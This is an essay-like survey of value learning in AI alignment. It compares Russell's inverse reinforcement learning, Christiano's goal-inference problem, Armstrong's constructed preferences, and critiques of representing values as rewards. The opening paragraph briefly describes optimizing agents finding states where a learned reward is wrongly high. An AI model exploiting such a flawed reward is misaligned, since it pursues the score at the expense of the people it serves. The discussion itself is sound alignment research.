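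The same 1,000 trips provide little evidence of how the reward would perform if a powerful system used it to redesign the city's transport, because those decisions fall outside the range of cases that the test sampled. A system that searches widely for the highest-scoring plan is also likely to find cases where the reward is wrongly high, as McKinney and colleagues' agents did in the unvisited room. People may not know whether the plan is good until decades later, if at all.

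### Russell's case for behaviour as evidence

Stuart Russell has long proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values, because people would not have to write their values down, which they do badly, and because evidence is plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans mention trillions of data points in Facebook's logs, along with videos, history books and literature. No single observation has to be decisive if the learner stays uncertain, and in an assistance game an uncertain agent has a reason to ask or defer. Russell's approach also allows for many of the difficulties. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that he discusses changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour.

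Alice's case supports this view up to a point. The learner avoided false confidence once it was uncertain about how she made decisions as well as what she wanted. But someone had to include hyperbolic discounting in its list of possibilities. When it was left out, six more days of evidence made the learner more certain and more wrong. Even a longer list would cover only the biases psychologists have already described.

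Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest deriving the biases from one principle, resource rationality. It assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so a habit can be a sensible way to avoid lengthy planning. A learner that assumes this can infer a goal from a failed plan, and it gives more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the principle may avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found when a learner prefers simple explanations. It is more plausible than perfect rationality and more general than a list of biases. But the learner still has to assume it from the start, and addictions like Bob's do not obviously come from an efficient use of limited thought.

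### Christiano's case that unlimited data would not be enough

Christiano sets aside the practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it far from solved.

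A perfect model of a person only makes it possible to imitate that person. A perfect model of a weak chess player would predict every blunder, but to help the player win, a system must also know which moves are blunders. The rules of chess determine this by defining what counts as winning. When someone designs a city or runs a company, nothing in the record of their behaviour shows which decisions are mistakes. Greater predictive accuracy cannot identify them, because a model that predicts a mistake perfectly is just as accurate whether or not it labels the decision a mistake. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

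Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains such as driving to a destination, where a simple model of human mistakes is roughly right. The essay on narrow learning argues that such inference may be more useful than it appears. People have clear intermediate goals, such as keeping control of their AI systems, gaining resources and better understanding what they want. A capable system could pursue these goals without settling any deep question about value. It could also help people deliberate and then be guided by their considered conclusions.

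This is a good reason not to treat full values as the only worthwhile target, but it does not remove the problem. Intermediate goals depend on circumstances. A person who wants dollars would stop wanting them if they became worthless, but a system that had learned only the intermediate goal might keep collecting them. Christiano also acknowledges that "control" needs a definition that still works in new situations. He expects narrow learning to make the control of even very powerful systems much simpler, but says the relationship between the two is not yet well understood.

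*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* disputes the older expectation that it would be very hard to get human values out of a model of people, and cites GPT-4 as evidence. Written text contains people's own judgements about which acts are mistakes, so a language model can describe Bob's smoking as an addiction without inferring this from his purchases. This is another reason to doubt the claim that machines can't gain such insight. But a system can describe someone's values accurately without acting on them, and text helps least where people have not yet formed a view.

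### Armstrong's case that people construct their values

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the planner and reward argument, doubts that there is always a finished set of values to find. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises his alternative. A learner would collect "partial preferences", each a judgement that A is better than B within the mental model the person was using at the time. It would sort these by level, placing preferences about preferences above preferences about things, and combine them from the top down into one utility function that scores whole histories of the world.

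Suppose someone says they want money and confirms it when asked again. In ordinary life, money goes with comfort, security and respect, so the person has never needed to distinguish them. A learner that treats the answer as the true reward will maximise money. If the answer is only a partial preference, the learner should ask about cases where money doesn't bring those other things, and the person may have to work out an answer on the spot. Armstrong's later work, discussed in AXRP episode 18 (2022), concerns how an AI can extend a concept sensibly to unfamiliar cases, such as a new combination of sausage and bread that may or may not be a hot dog.

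Psychology gives this view some support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite findings that people's stated preferences about an experience vary with when they are asked, and that preferences adapt to what is available. If Armstrong is right, the usual measures of error are meaningless in such cases. Regret, for example, depends on the true reward, which doesn't exist until the person has worked out an answer.

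The idea that people construct their preferences when asked is easy to overstate. In the survey of student drivers, 18 of 21 disliked being stuck behind a slow driver and none liked it, and there is little reason to think they invented this dislike for the survey. The students were evenly split on exploring unfamiliar areas, but each of them could still have had a settled preference. Construction probably matters most in situations people have never faced, which are also the ones where a powerful system would most need guidance.

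*Some Comments* is sympathetic to Armstrong's aim but raises a harder objection. The method needs an AI whose understanding of the world matches people's, and nobody can yet say in a principled way what it should match. Two designers could make different reasonable choices and get different utility functions, and the person's behaviour would not show which was right.

### Whether values take the form of a reward

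Russell, Christiano and Armstrong disagree about how to find a person's values, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a reward function could express those values at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise a wider habit of treating preferences as values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most do not define values and use "preferences" instead.

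Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, while whether handing over £20 keeps a promise depends on what someone said last week. They accept that a designer can fix this by adding "has promised £20" to the state, or by using a utility function that scores whole histories. But the first fix covers only the history that someone thought to include, and the second allows so many functions that behaviour can hardly narrow them down. The objection therefore counts against simple rewards more than against numerical scores in general.

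Their objection about incomparable values is stronger. Suppose a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person cannot say which is better. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra £100 for moving would settle the matter:

U(move) = U(stay) and U(move + £100) > U(move), so U(move + £100) > U(stay)

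Many people would remain undecided between some options because they consider neither better, yet don't consider them equal. A reward function that gives each option a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments indicating that people have such gaps in their preferences.

Several reward functions can together represent a gap in a person's ranking if one option counts as better only when all of them agree. Lazzati and Metelli also use a set of candidate rewards, but theirs represents what the learner does not know, so more feedback should shrink it. If the person has no ranking, more feedback should leave the gap in place, and a method that continues until one reward remains will attribute to the person a preference they do not have. An agent that must decide alone will in effect rank the options by acting,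 but one that recognises the gap can leave the choice to the person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a bare preference omits the reasons behind it, which are needed to predict what the person would endorse in a new case. They propose a three-stage model of decisions in which people evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weigh those standards against each other as far as the context allows, and then act. A reward function that adds up features can imitate part of this process, but it does not record why the person made a trade-off. The three-stage model is harder to learn from data. They concede that decisions alone may contain too little information about the standards, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about words such as "helpful".

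They think a reward can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The taxi study involves a task of this kind, so its success is not evidence against their view. They add that the judgements used to train language models are also narrow. An annotator who says which answer follows the instructions better is judging one kind of quality, not what would be best for the user's life. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this point and adds that such judgements are a snapshot, while users and the world keep changing.

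For general assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the user's preferences with standards suited to the system's role, negotiated by the people it affects. *Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that such standards may sometimes override preferences. An assistant that followed them could refuse to encourage Bob's smoking without first proving what he truly values. But the people who negotiate the standards may disagree, and they will not foresee every case. If a system learns what "a good assistant" means from examples, many different rules will fit those examples too.
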